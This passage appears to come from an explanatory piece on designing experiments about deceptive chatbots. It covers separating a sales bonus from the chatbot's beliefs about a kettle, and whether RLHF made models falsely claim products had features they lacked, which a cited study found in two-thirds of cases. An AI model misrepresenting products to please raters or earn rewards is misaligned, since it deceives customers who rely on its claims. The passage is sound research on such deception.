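The two changes also have to be independent. A chatbot that learns of an unusually large bonus might infer that the shop is trying to get rid of bad stock, and so doubt the kettle. The researchers should therefore check in all four kinds of trial which kettles it would send for repair. If the bonus changes those decisions, it has changed the belief as well as the incentive. A chatbot might also expect the shop to cancel the bonus when a customer returns a leaking kettle, which would give the chatbot a selfish reason to be honest. The instructions would have to rule that out.

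Researchers can easily add or remove a bonus in a prompt, but to change an aim that a model acquired in training, they would have to vary the training itself. Marketplace compared models before and after RLHF, which leaves open whether the change came from rewarding satisfaction or from something else about the procedure. A third version of each model, trained the same way except that the raters could see the product list, would help to settle this. If that version still claimed in two-thirds of cases that products had features they lacked, the raters' ignorance would not be the explanation.
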